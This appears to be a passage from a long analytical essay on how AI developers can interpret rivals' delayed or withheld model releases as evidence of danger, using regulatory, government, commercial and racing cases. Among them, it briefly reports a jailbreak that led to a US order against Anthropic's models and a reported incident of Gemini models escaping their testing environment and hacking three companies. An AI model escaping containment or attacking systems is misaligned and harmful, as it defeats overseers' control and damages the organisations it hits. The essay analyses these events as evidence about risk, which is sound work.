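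The GovAI figures do not give a general estimate of s, however. The 56 regulatory cases make up 82% of the 68 delays and non-releases, but this is the share among cases where a company had already held back. Each of the 375 releases could have reached the EU and the UK on time, and regulation was the main obstacle in only about 7% of those 750 opportunities. Even that lower figure covers only models that a company was willing to release somewhere, so the dataset excludes any model that a company found too frightening to release at all.

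### Where the comparison fails

When a company releases a system in some regions but not others, that is better evidence that the company does not consider the system dangerous than that the law caused the gap. Some local causes have nothing to do with law, and a few could involve danger. For example, a company might have tested a model's safeguards thoroughly in English but not in Polish.

The comparison is also weaker for limited releases. Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model* that OpenAI offered the EU access to its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May 2026, while Anthropic had no such agreement for its model, Mythos. When a company gives a system only to partners it has chosen, a regional gap may show whom it trusts with a dangerous tool. That is a judgment about the risk from the users as well as from the system.

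A company may also blame the law for a product that is not ready. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), an opinion piece on a German technology blog, suggests that Siri AI was unfinished and that Apple found it convenient to blame the EU. The assistant was in beta and did not yet support German. But Apple had released it on iPhones in other countries and on Macs in the EU, so an unfinished product cannot be the whole explanation. The excuse would be harder to detect if a company had released nothing anywhere, because the company could say it was waiting for regulators when its safety tests had gone badly.

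Lawmakers may also have written the rule because of a real hazard. The Irish regulator wanted to see Google's assessment of the risks to personal data, so a developer worried about privacy could reasonably treat Bard's delay as a warning. The developer would learn almost nothing from it about whether Bard could help with a cyberattack. Apple's explanation for withholding Siri AI also includes a risk judgment, about the danger of giving rival assistants deep access to a phone. A developer planning an assistant with similar powers might consider that danger, while remembering that the argument also protects Apple from competition.

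Finally, an order can apply everywhere at once, leaving no region for comparison. European law also provided no regional comparison in the first five months of 2026. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model from the EU or UK in that period. It suggests that American national-security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

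### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5, a widely available model with strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5, a more powerful version for trusted users. Soon afterwards, on 12 June, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to be sure of complying (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

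The directive was an export control, a legal tool for preventing foreign access to sensitive technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's concern, but it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, the order reportedly came after Amazon reported a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, and the White House was worried about China gaining access to the model. Anthropic said the technique it had reviewed amounted to asking the model to read a specific piece of software and fix its flaws. This had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic restored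 customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July as part of an agreement, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Anthropic released Fable 5 after outside organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, and it judged the remaining risk comparable to that of models already on the market. The release is better evidence of this judgment than its protest after the suspension, because a company whose best product has just been recalled has an obvious motive to call the danger small. A rival should therefore count Anthropic as having released the model, even though the suspension alone might suggest that Anthropic had found something alarming.

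The government's judgment of the risk is harder to infer. Its order distinguished users by nationality, so in principle an American company could have kept using Mythos 5. This suggests that officials feared what certain people would do with the model, rather than dangerous actions the model would take on its own. The order is therefore very weak evidence for a developer worried about loss of control.

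The government's order is more relevant to a developer worried about cyberattacks, because officials may have known something that Anthropic did not. There is some reason to take the report behind the order seriously, because it came from Amazon. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* notes that Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it stood to lose from a suspension, though it also builds its own models. But if Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, it is odd that officials acted only against Anthropic's models. They may have thought Fable 5 was more dangerous in ways they did not disclose, or they may have acted on one report without comparing the models. Stratechery's author, Ben Thompson, found too many facts in dispute to settle the matter, but he thought that even if these models were not powerful enough to justify such an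 order, a later model would be.

### The government's request about GPT-5.6

Soon after the suspension, OpenAI decided to give its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at first. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the federal government had asked for the staggered release. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a more general release a couple of weeks later. From outside, OpenAI's decision looked like Anthropic's decision in April to share Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, only with selected partners. The government had its own objections to wider access to Mythos Preview.

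Without this leak, a rival might well have assumed that OpenAI chose a limited release because its own tests were worrying. Once the rival knows about the request, the limited release is much weaker evidence of worrying test results.

OpenAI's own judgment is harder to see here than Anthropic's was, because the government intervened before general release. Altman hoped for a wider release within weeks, which suggests he thought the model was safe enough, and one of The Information's sources said he called the preview the best way to get the model released widely as soon as possible. But OpenAI might have chosen a limited preview even if the government hadn't asked for one. Because this was a request and not an order, OpenAI could presumably have refused. However, it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and its agreement may show only that it wanted to avoid the same treatment.

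The request is stronger evidence of danger the more selective officials are in making such requests. If they asked for a staggered release of every advanced model, the request would not be evidence about GPT-5.6 in particular. The Information described growing confusion in the industry about the government's wish to review models before release, so outsiders could not easily tell whether GPT-5.6 had caused particular concern or was simply the next model due for release.

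Companies can also hold back because they expect a government order. After June 2026, an American developer with a strong cybersecurity model had reason to delay its release, or to weaken the model first, simply to avoid being treated as Anthropic had been. Rivals would have no directive to read and no regional differences in availability to compare. Unless someone inside the company talked, they could easily conclude that it held back because it thought the model was dangerous.

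## Holding back because the system is missing, disappointing or too expensive to run

Even a rival that no law or government has stopped may have nothing worth releasing. Four quite different companies look the same from outside:

- one that has no comparable system
- one that built a system which then performed poorly
- one that has a good system but can't afford to run it for customers
- one that has a good system, could afford to run it, and is waiting

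A company's restraint can be evidence that it sees danger only if it has a capable system and enough computing power to run it. Even then, the company may simply prefer to let a competitor go first. A company without a system has had nothing to decide. A company with a poor system may think it harmless, but that tells a developer with a more capable system little about its own. A company short of computing power may be worried too, but it would have held back anyway.

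In the earlier formula, the first three conditions all add to s, the probability that a rival has another reason to hold back. Suppose a developer thinks each of its four rivals has a 30% chance of having no system, a 20% chance of having a poor one and a 10% chance of having one too expensive to run. If nothing else could have stopped them, s is 0.6. In the worked example with four refusals, the chance that the step is good is then 65%, and the developer should release.

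Suppose it discovers that one of the four had a good, affordable system all along. The chance drops to 33%, and the developer should hold back. If it discovers instead that this rival had no system, the chance rises to 72%. Learning what one rival had can therefore reverse the decision.

### Meta's Behemoth

In April 2025 Meta released two smaller models in its Llama 4 family and promoted a much larger one, Behemoth, which it said already beat similar models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on certain tests. Meta had planned to launch Behemoth that month, but postponed it to June and then to "fall or later", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) notes that Meta had never publicly committed to a date. Without the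 Journal's unnamed sources, outsiders might not have known that the model was late.

Those sources said engineers were struggling to improve the model. PYMNTS's *Meta Delays Rollout of Behemoth AI Model Amid Performance Concerns* reported concern that it would not live up to Meta's public claims.

Two months later the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of weak internal results. Testing reportedly stopped when Meta set up a new Superintelligence Lab, whose leading members discussed instead building a closed model, which outsiders could not download. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* quotes a Meta spokesperson, who replied that the company would go on releasing open models but also that "we haven't released everything we've developed historically".

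Behemoth therefore existed, and the evidence suggests it performed poorly. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, but their accounts, published two months apart, agree.

At the end of July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field. He wrote that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. A rival that had read this letter but none of the leaks could easily have concluded that Meta was withholding Behemoth because it was dangerous, rather than because it had failed. Meta would not have had to lie to give that impression. But the letter was about future systems, and Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, points out that companies also have a commercial reason to keep their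 models closed, since competitors can copy open ones.

### DeepSeek's missing R2

The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for R1, a cheap and capable open model. It planned to release a successor, R2, in May but did not. The Financial Times reported the reason in August, citing three people familiar with the matter.

DeepSeek delayed its R2 model mainly because of chip problems, according to *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025). Chinese regulators had encouraged the company to replace its American Nvidia chips with Huawei's Ascend chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* says that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on the Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for running the finished model. KrASIA's *DeepSeek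 delays R2 launch over chip woes* (2025) adds that labelling the training data took longer than expected.

If this account is right, DeepSeek had no R2 to release that spring, so its restraint was not evidence of danger. Other Chinese labs that gave in to the same encouragement could have run into the same trouble at the same time, and their silence would then have had the same cause.

The three articles all repeat the Financial Times' story, so a developer should count them as one report, not three.

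### Gemini 3.5 Pro and the model that replaced it

Google sells small, fast models as Flash and larger, more expensive ones as Pro. In May 2026 it said its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would arrive in June. Google was already using the model internally, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*, so some version of it existed.

Google did not release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* cites a Bloomberg report that Google changed its training data late that month to improve the model's coding, with "disappointing" results. Current and former employees also blamed the company's many layers of management and overlapping coding projects, according to Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro*. Publicly, Google said only that it was testing the model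 with partners.

Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded several internal candidates because they did not improve enough on Flash. It is hard to tell how much of that decision was due to poor performance and how much to cost, because a small improvement over Flash might have justified a release if the larger model had been cheap to run. Google said its computing supply was constrained, and Pro models need more computing power than Flash models even to modify.

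On 30 September Google said it would never release Gemini 3.5 Pro. It introduced a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, but at first released it only to selected cybersecurity partners, without giving a date for the public. The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* reports that Google was also taking part in the Trump administration's voluntary process for examining models before release. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that access was being extended to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

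For those thirteen days, Google had a good system and chose to wait. Risk probably played some part, because the general version has safeguards against misuse for hacking. Only vetted defenders can get a version without them, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. But Google may have been waiting for the government or launching in stages. Even so, this short wait is better evidence of concern about risk than the summer without Gemini 3.5 Pro.

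Poor performance is still the most likely explanation for what happened that summer, but it may not be the only one. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. Google might have had safety worries about 3.5 Pro that its disappointed engineers didn't know about or didn't mention. However, it released a stronger model within weeks, which it probably wouldn't have done if it thought capable models in general were too dangerous to sell. It could have fixed a particular problem in the meantime, since Engadget also reports that Google added measures to stop Argon acting without a user's prompting.

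### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI's delay in the summer of 2025 is the hardest of these to interpret. In April, Sam Altman had promised an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. OpenAI postponed it once in June. On 12 July, a few days before the new launch date, Altman wrote that the company needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not yet know how long this would take. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reproduces much of his post.

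The stated reason is plausible. A company can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but as Altman said, it cannot pull back weights that people have downloaded. OpenAI had not released a language model's weights since GPT-2, in 2019, so it had little recent practice at doing so.

But Aidan Clark, who led the team, gave a different reason for the delay. He wrote that OpenAI wanted a model "we're proud of along every axis", which could include performance. Silicon UK reports that OpenAI was aiming to beat other open models after DeepSeek had set off a wave of competition. If the model had fallen behind, OpenAI would have had good reason to keep working on it, and "safety tests" would have been a more flattering explanation. Both explanations could also be true, if one team was checking for danger while another improved the model.

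OpenAI released the model as gpt-oss on 5 August, 24 days after Altman's post. The company said it had retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and that even this copy stayed below the risk level it classes as "High". This test supports Altman's account, because anyone who downloads a model can try to retrain it the same way. It does not show that testing filled all 24 days, or that OpenAI would have launched on time if the tests had been finished.

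A rival watching in July should not have taken the delay as strong evidence of danger, even if it believed Altman completely. A company that always tests a model before releasing it will pause for safe and dangerous models alike, so the pause has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The word "additional" might mean that earlier tests had found something, which would raise the ratio a little. A company reveals its own judgment by what it decides after seeing the results, and OpenAI decided to release the model.

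### Working out what a rival has

In each of these cases, the developer needs to know what its rival could have released. Outsiders often look first at the rival's computing power. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute, cites a report that DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by mid-2022.

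An estimate like this can rule out capability more reliably than it can establish it. A company with a few hundred chips almost certainly hasn't trained a leading model, but one with tens of thousands may have tried and failed. Counting High-Flyer's A100s would not have revealed that DeepSeek was attempting its next training run on a different kind of chip.

Outsiders find it even harder to judge whether a rival has enough computing power to serve a model, because that depends on how much the company can spare from its existing customers. Observers have also raised this question about Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Shao reports that Google's traffic from outside developers grew from about 16 billion to 22 billion tokens (small pieces of text) per minute in one quarter of 2026. Google announced this growth, but outsiders could not see how many chips were left over.

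Published prices give a rough idea of running costs. At launch Google charged $2 per million input tokens for Argon and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of what OpenAI charged for its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. But Engadget reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found Argon cost 60% as much as Astra per completed task. Argon must have used about three times as many tokens per task as Astra, so the price per token made it look much cheaper than it was.

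Google also planned to double Argon's prices after 30 November. If nothing else changed, a task would then cost about 20% more on Argon than on Astra. The launch price may therefore reflect Google's desire for customers more than the cost of serving them. An unreleased model has no price, so outsiders have to guess what it costs to run from the prices of the company's other models.

A developer can also measure how far a company trails the leaders. Artificial Analysis combines many test scores into an index, and the research group Epoch AI uses a similar index to estimate how many months one group of developers lags behind another. On 3 September 2026, Google's best public model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth on Artificial Analysis's index. A developer relying on this ranking would have assumed that Google had nothing to match Astra.

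Twelve days later, a model labelled "3.8 Flash" appeared on LMArena, a public site where users compare models, and performed almost as well as Astra. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *谷歌推出了个“做题家”* that Google later confirmed the model was Argon. So Google had a model nearly as good as Astra at least four weeks before making it generally available, while its best official product was far down the rankings.

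Measured lags depend on which models companies have released, or at least allowed others to test, so a company that withholds its best model out of fear appears to have fallen behind. Anyone who uses the lag to judge whether the company could have released a strong model will then wrongly leave it out when counting companies that held back because of risk.

Outside evaluators are more reliable than a lab's own results, but they need a model to test. Google's results put Argon first or joint first in 13 of 18 tests, but Google chose which tests to publish. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests and still placed Argon level with Astra overall. It could not have tested a model that Google kept to itself. Government evaluators may see a model earlier, but rivals can't count on seeing their findings.

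Much of the evidence about Behemoth, R2 and Gemini 3.5 Pro came from leaks. Employees see test results that outsiders don't, and their reports of failure are fairly credible when several of them give the same account independently. But many engineers will know that a model writes poor code, while perhaps only a few people will know that it did something alarming in a safety test, and those few may be less willing to talk to reporters. An accurate leak about poor performance therefore doesn't rule out that the company also held the model back over safety concerns.

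A later release is the best evidence, though it often comes too late to use. Argon's release showed that Google could build a leading model and was willing to sell one. A developer that had to decide in August could not have known either fact.

### Disguising a failure or a success

A company has good reasons to describe a failed model as a dangerous one. Investors, customers and job candidates may turn away from a company that has fallen behind, and competitors will point it out. Shao reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, mocked Google's missing flagship in September 2026 with the words "gemini who?" A company that says its model is too powerful to release can seem both advanced and responsible, and outsiders can't test the claim until the model is released.

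The public record of these cases contains little evidence of companies falsely blaming danger for their delays. Meta and Google did not attribute their delays to danger, even though leaks were embarrassing both of them. A false claim of danger could attract regulators or alarm customers, and employees who knew the truth could expose it. A developer should be suspicious of an unsupported safety explanation, but it shouldn't assume that every company with a weak model will offer one.

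Hiding a success can be easier. When Argon appeared under the Flash name, Google could see how people rated it against its competitors without announcing a new flagship. If a company reveals a much better model too early, customers may stop paying for the current one and rivals may speed up their own work. The company may also receive a government request like the one OpenAI received over GPT-5.6.

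A developer that mistakes a rival's failure for caution will be too pessimistic about the safety of its own system. It will be too optimistic if the rival secretly succeeded and held back out of concern, because it will think the rival was unable to go ahead when the rival in fact chose not to.

### When inability began as a refusal

A company's lack of a system may be evidence about danger. As Bostrom and colleagues noted, the company may have no system today because it was unwilling to build one earlier.

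Extending the worked example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a lab has an even chance of lacking the money, chips or skill to build the system, regardless of the system's value. If it has all three, it makes a rough early estimate of that value, with a typical error twice as large as in later tests, and abandons the project if the estimate is below zero. It then abandons 69% of harmful projects and 31% of good ones. Overall, the lab ends up without a system in 85% of harmful cases and 65% of good ones, so the lack of a system has a likelihood ratio of 1.3.

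Four such labs would lower the chance that the step is good from 88% to 73%. A developer that ignored them because they had nothing to release would keep its estimate at 88%. But if each lab had a 90% chance of lacking the means, the estimate would fall only to 86%. Most companies have never come close to being able to train a leading AI model, so their lack of one provides almost no evidence.

The evidence is stronger when a lab had the means and used them for something else. Estimates of computing power therefore also help here, because a lab with plenty of chips and no comparable model is more likely to have turned the project down than a lab with few chips. But the lab with plenty of chips may also have made a bad bet or organised itself poorly, as Google's employees complained. The developer should therefore look for evidence of the decision itself, such as a cancelled project, a public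 explanation, or researchers who left when the work stopped.

Sometimes the refusal is public. Bostrom and colleagues describe how a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed the dangers. The pause lasted until a conference in February 1975. A laboratory that respected the pause would have had fewer results to publish or use that winter, but anyone who knew about the agreement could see why.

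Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to start training its next model in January instead of that month could have a similar effect. If Anthropic doesn't make up the delay, it will have no new model ready for some weeks in 2027 because of that decision. A rival would have to remember the announcement to know that Anthropic had chosen the delay and wasn't simply unable to release a model sooner, although Amodei said he was not responding to a particular danger.

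An old refusal also deserves less weight than a recent one, because the lab never tested the finished system. It may have feared a design that nobody built, or dangers that later safeguards reduced. It may since have changed its mind and found it could no longer catch up.

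## Protecting a reputation or letting others go first

A company with a good system, enough chips to run it and no legal obstacle may still do better by letting a competitor release one first. It may also fear that a flawed product would embarrass it. Either motive can keep the company out of a market for months, even if it has no concern about serious danger.

### What a follower gains and gives up

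A fast follower is a firm that deliberately lets a competitor go first and then copies or improves on what worked. Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), a survey of economic and management research, explains when this is profitable. Copying usually costs less than inventing. A follower can also see whether customers want the product before spending much on it, and avoid the pioneer's mistakes. But the pioneer gains experience, takes scarce resources and wins customers who may later find it inconvenient to switch. An AI pioneer also collects data from early users that can help improve its next model.

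Suppose a company can spend $1 billion to launch a product that has a 70% chance of finding customers. If the product sells, the company will earn $100 million a month for two years. Going first is worth $680 million on average. If the company instead waits six months, it can choose to enter only if a competitor's product has sold, and copying cuts its development cost to $500 million. Waiting is then worth $910 million on average, even though the company loses six months of sales. But if the pioneer's customers are loyal enough to halve the follower's monthly profit, waiting is worth only $280 million.

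This calculation doesn't depend on whether the product is dangerous, so a policy of letting others go first raises s, the probability that a rival has another reason to hold back. In the earlier example, with four refusals and s = 0.5 for each rival, the chance of a good step was 54%. If the developer learns that one of the four rivals always lets others go first, it should ignore that rival's refusal, and the chance rises to 65%.

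A follower might also wait to see whether the pioneer's system causes harm. A company that is unsure about the danger has more reason to wait than one that is confident of safety, so restraint is weak evidence of doubt about safety. But a company can wait without thinking that the system is probably harmful.

If several companies prefer to go second, they may all wait for one another. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes earlier work by the economist Helen Weeds, who compared such firms to marathon runners pacing one another and putting off the sprint. A developer watching them would see every company holding back, even if each thought its own product was safe.

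### Microsoft's plan to stay "off-frontier"

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described this strategy unusually clearly in April 2025. He said it was cheaper to build models three or six months after the leaders, according to NBC San Diego's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models* (2025). He called this "off-frontier" and said Microsoft aimed "to really play a very tight second". He said that building the world's best model first would be very expensive and would unnecessarily duplicate the work of OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion.

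Microsoft could wait because it was already selling OpenAI's models in its own products. OpenAI introduced a model that reasons before answering in September 2024, and Microsoft's Copilot assistant had a similar feature only weeks later. A rival should therefore have counted Microsoft as willing to release advanced systems, whoever had built them. One that noticed only that Microsoft had no leading model of its own might have mistaken this for a refusal to release such systems.

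Suleyman's explanation in April also left out the limits in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. In November he told Fortune that the agreement had barred Microsoft from pursuing its own artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the agreement even capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model, which Suleyman called "a big limitation". Microsoft may have liked the economics of following, but the agreement meant it was not free to lead even if it had wanted to.

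The company had already begun to change course. In August 2025 it announced its first in-house large text model, MAI-1-preview, and Suleyman told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*, that Microsoft had to be able to build the world's strongest models. In October a new agreement with OpenAI gave Microsoft the right to pursue AGI alone, according to The News International's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft is building its own AI superintelligence*. Suleyman formed a superintelligence team the next month and said he wanted a culture focused on "the absolute frontier", though he expected it to take several years to get there. A reorganisation in March 2026 let him concentrate on building models, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence*.

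In June 2026 Microsoft released a reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, to selected customers. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) gives its score on a difficult coding test as 53%, about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic had released that model in February. Microsoft was therefore about four months behind on this test, as Suleyman had planned in 2025. But he was no longer trying to be second, and he told Semafor that Microsoft had the resources to catch up. An outside observer can't tell from a four-month lag whether a company has chosen it or is struggling to close it.

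By October Suleyman was claiming more. According to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, he told employees that Microsoft had used a quarter of the computing power to build a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A base model is one that has been through only the first stage of training. His comparison rested on Microsoft's private tests. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft had finished the first stage of training its largest model, MAI-Base-2, but was still refining it.

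Microsoft still sells its models partly on price, as a follower would. In November 2026 it released seven models, including a coding model that Microsoft said reached 98% of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price (Microsoft AI, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*, 2026).

Microsoft's history with Copilot also shows why a company might doubt the value of going first. Semafor's Reed Albergotti writes that Microsoft clearly moved first, but that others then made the best products, including ChatGPT for consumers and Claude for coding. In his view, AI is not a winner-take-all market.

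### Google's reputation and LaMDA

Google had a conversational model called LaMDA before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but had not made it generally available. At a staff meeting that December, an employee asked whether this had been a "missed opportunity", Entrepreneur reports. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small startup and had to move more conservatively, according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2022). In Gizmodo's account, the executives argued that a chatbot's mistakes could damage people's trust in Google's other products.

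That month Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT "for anything important right now". The two companies therefore seem to have broadly agreed that their chatbots were unreliable, but they made different decisions about release. Unlike OpenAI, Google had a trusted search engine to protect. In the earlier model, this means Google had a higher threshold for release, so its restraint is weaker evidence of danger.

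A company is more likely to fear embarrassment if its chatbot often invents facts or insults people, so a rival could reasonably have taken Google's caution as a sign that such chatbots made frequent errors. But embarrassment is a poor guide to how serious a harm is. Rude replies can humiliate a company within hours yet hurt almost nobody, and a polite, accurate chatbot might help someone plan a serious attack without anyone finding out.

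Google may also have held back to protect its search business, a motive its executives did not mention. 9to5Google (2022) notes that some people in the industry were already saying chatbots could replace Google Search. Because Google profits from search, it had less to gain from a product that might draw people away from it. This motive would explain Google's hesitation about as well as concern for its reputation does, and executives would have found it awkward to admit to employees.

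Google reorganised some of its teams in response to ChatGPT's success, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. In February 2023, about two months after the staff meeting, it demonstrated its own chatbot, Bard. The demonstration went badly, and by early March employees were questioning the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about the company's plans, according to Mollman (2023).

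Concern for its reputation can explain both why Google delayed releasing a chatbot and why it later hurried to release one. Before ChatGPT, Google risked looking careless if it released a chatbot that made mistakes. Afterwards, it risked looking slow if it didn't release one, and its mistakes would stand out less because people had already seen ChatGPT make them.

### When a competitor ships

If a company holds back a system until a competitor releases a similar one and then quickly releases its own, it was probably not acting on a fixed estimate of the danger. Google reversed course after a competitor's release, even though that release did not make Google's model any more accurate.

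Google might have released a chatbot in early 2023 even without ChatGPT. Pichai had told staff in December that it planned "a lot" in this area for the coming year, and Dean had said that Google wanted to put its language models into real products. The reorganisation is evidence that ChatGPT at least sped up these plans. A developer applying the test to another company should look for similar evidence that the competitor's release caused the change, because companies working on the same technology often finish at about the same time.

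A company may also have changed its estimate of the risk for good reason. By February 2023, Google had watched the public use ChatGPT for about two months and had seen what went wrong. If it had worried that people would believe everything a chatbot told them, it now had some evidence about whether they did. It would have learned much less about the chance of a rare disaster.

A sincerely worried lab can also reply that a competitor's release reduces the benefit of waiting, even if the lab's estimate of the danger stays the same. Suppose a lab expects its system to do 10 units of harm and 6 units of good, so it holds back. A competitor then releases a similar system. If 8 of the 10 units of harm will now happen anyway, the lab's release would add only 2. If it would still add 3 units of good, the lab should release its system.

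This reply is stronger for some dangers than for others. If the lab fears that criminals will use the system to write malicious software, a second system may add little danger, because they can already use the first. If it fears losing control of the system, each new system adds its own chance of failure. If two systems each have an independent 10% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%, so the second adds nearly as much danger as the first. A lab that had warned about loss of control and then followed a competitor within weeks would therefore need another justification, such as raising revenue to pay for safety research.

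Suppose a developer thinks a rival is equally likely to have held back over safety concerns or for commercial reasons. Suppose also that a commercially motivated rival would follow a competitor's release within three months 80% of the time, and a worried one 30% of the time. If the rival releases within three months, the chance that its motive was commercial rises to 73%. If it releases nothing in that time, the chance that it was worried rises to 78%. In this example, continued restraint is slightly stronger evidence of motive than a quick release, provided that the rival had a system it could have released.

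A developer deciding whether to go first would get the result too late, because its own release would be the test of its rivals. It can use their past behaviour instead. Bard gives it some reason to assume a higher s for Google the next time Google holds back, but less reason if the new system poses a different kind of danger.

### Racing when everyone shares the catastrophe

A lab might also release a system it fears if it expects a rival to release one first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* analyzes what happens when two players compete to deploy AGI and a failure by either would ruin both.

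Let W be the value of the system if it is safe, p the probability that it is safe, c the cost of deploying it and D each player's loss in a catastrophe. The follower receives a share f of the value and the leader receives the rest. Their expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − f)pW − (1 − p)D − c

Follower: fpW − (1 − p)D

A player prefers to lead if the first payoff is larger. The term (1 − p)D appears in both, so it cancels, and the player deploys once W exceeds

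c / ((1 − 2f)p).

Suppose c = 1, p = 0.5, D = 10, W = 6 and the follower gets nothing. Leading is worth −3 and following is worth −5, so the player deploys even though it expects to lose. If the catastrophe were ten times worse (D = 100), leading would be worth −48 and following −50, so leading would still be better by 2. The paper uses "suicide region" for the range of values in which players deploy at an expected loss, and this range grows as D rises.

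In this model, a player's choice to move or wait does not reveal how large it thinks the catastrophe would be. The choice does depend on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, because p remains in the threshold. In the example, a player would wait if it thought the chance of safe deployment was below one in six. Its restraint would then be evidence of great pessimism, but it would be waiting because it was unlikely to win anything, not to prevent a disaster.

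The result changes if a player trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own deployment would be safe with probability 0.5 and the rival's with probability 0.4. Deploying first then also reduces the chance of catastrophe by 0.1, a benefit that grows with D. With D = 5, the player deploys once W exceeds 1 instead of 2. With D = 20, it would deploy even a worthless system to stop the rival from going first. The first developer to deploy may therefore be the most frightened one, and another developer would be wrong to take that release as a sign of confidence.

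All this depends on each player expecting the other to deploy. If both could count on the other to wait, neither would suffer a catastrophe, and the size of D would matter again. The paper contrasts its result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who study the choice before a race begins. In their model, both players can stably hold back if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. The preemption paper also finds that a leader that knows its rival is far behind can stop worrying about being second, so it deploys only if the system is worth the risk. In the example, this means W must exceed 12. Restraint by a company with a long lead is therefore better evidence that it fears a catastrophe than restraint by one in a close race.

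### When slowing down reduces the danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a different result by letting each lab affect the total danger. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. More capability research brings an advanced system sooner and improves the lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs.

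With N identical labs, each lab causes 1/N of the total hazard. A lab that slows down therefore makes everyone safer, itself included, so the danger does not cancel. But the lab would also give up some of its chance at the prize. It accepts another month of delay only if this would reduce the industry's cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of catastrophe added up) by at least

Nr + k(N − 1)q,

if every lab slowed equally. Here r is the monthly discount rate, k measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and q is the prize's share of the industry's value. In Gan's main example there are three labs, r is 0.25%, k is 7.5% and q is one half, so the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. A common rule chosen to benefit all the labs would accept a delay that reduced the hazard by only 0.25%.

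The racing labs put half their computing power into research, take 18 months to get from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists, and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set k so that the labs would choose to put half their computing power into research.

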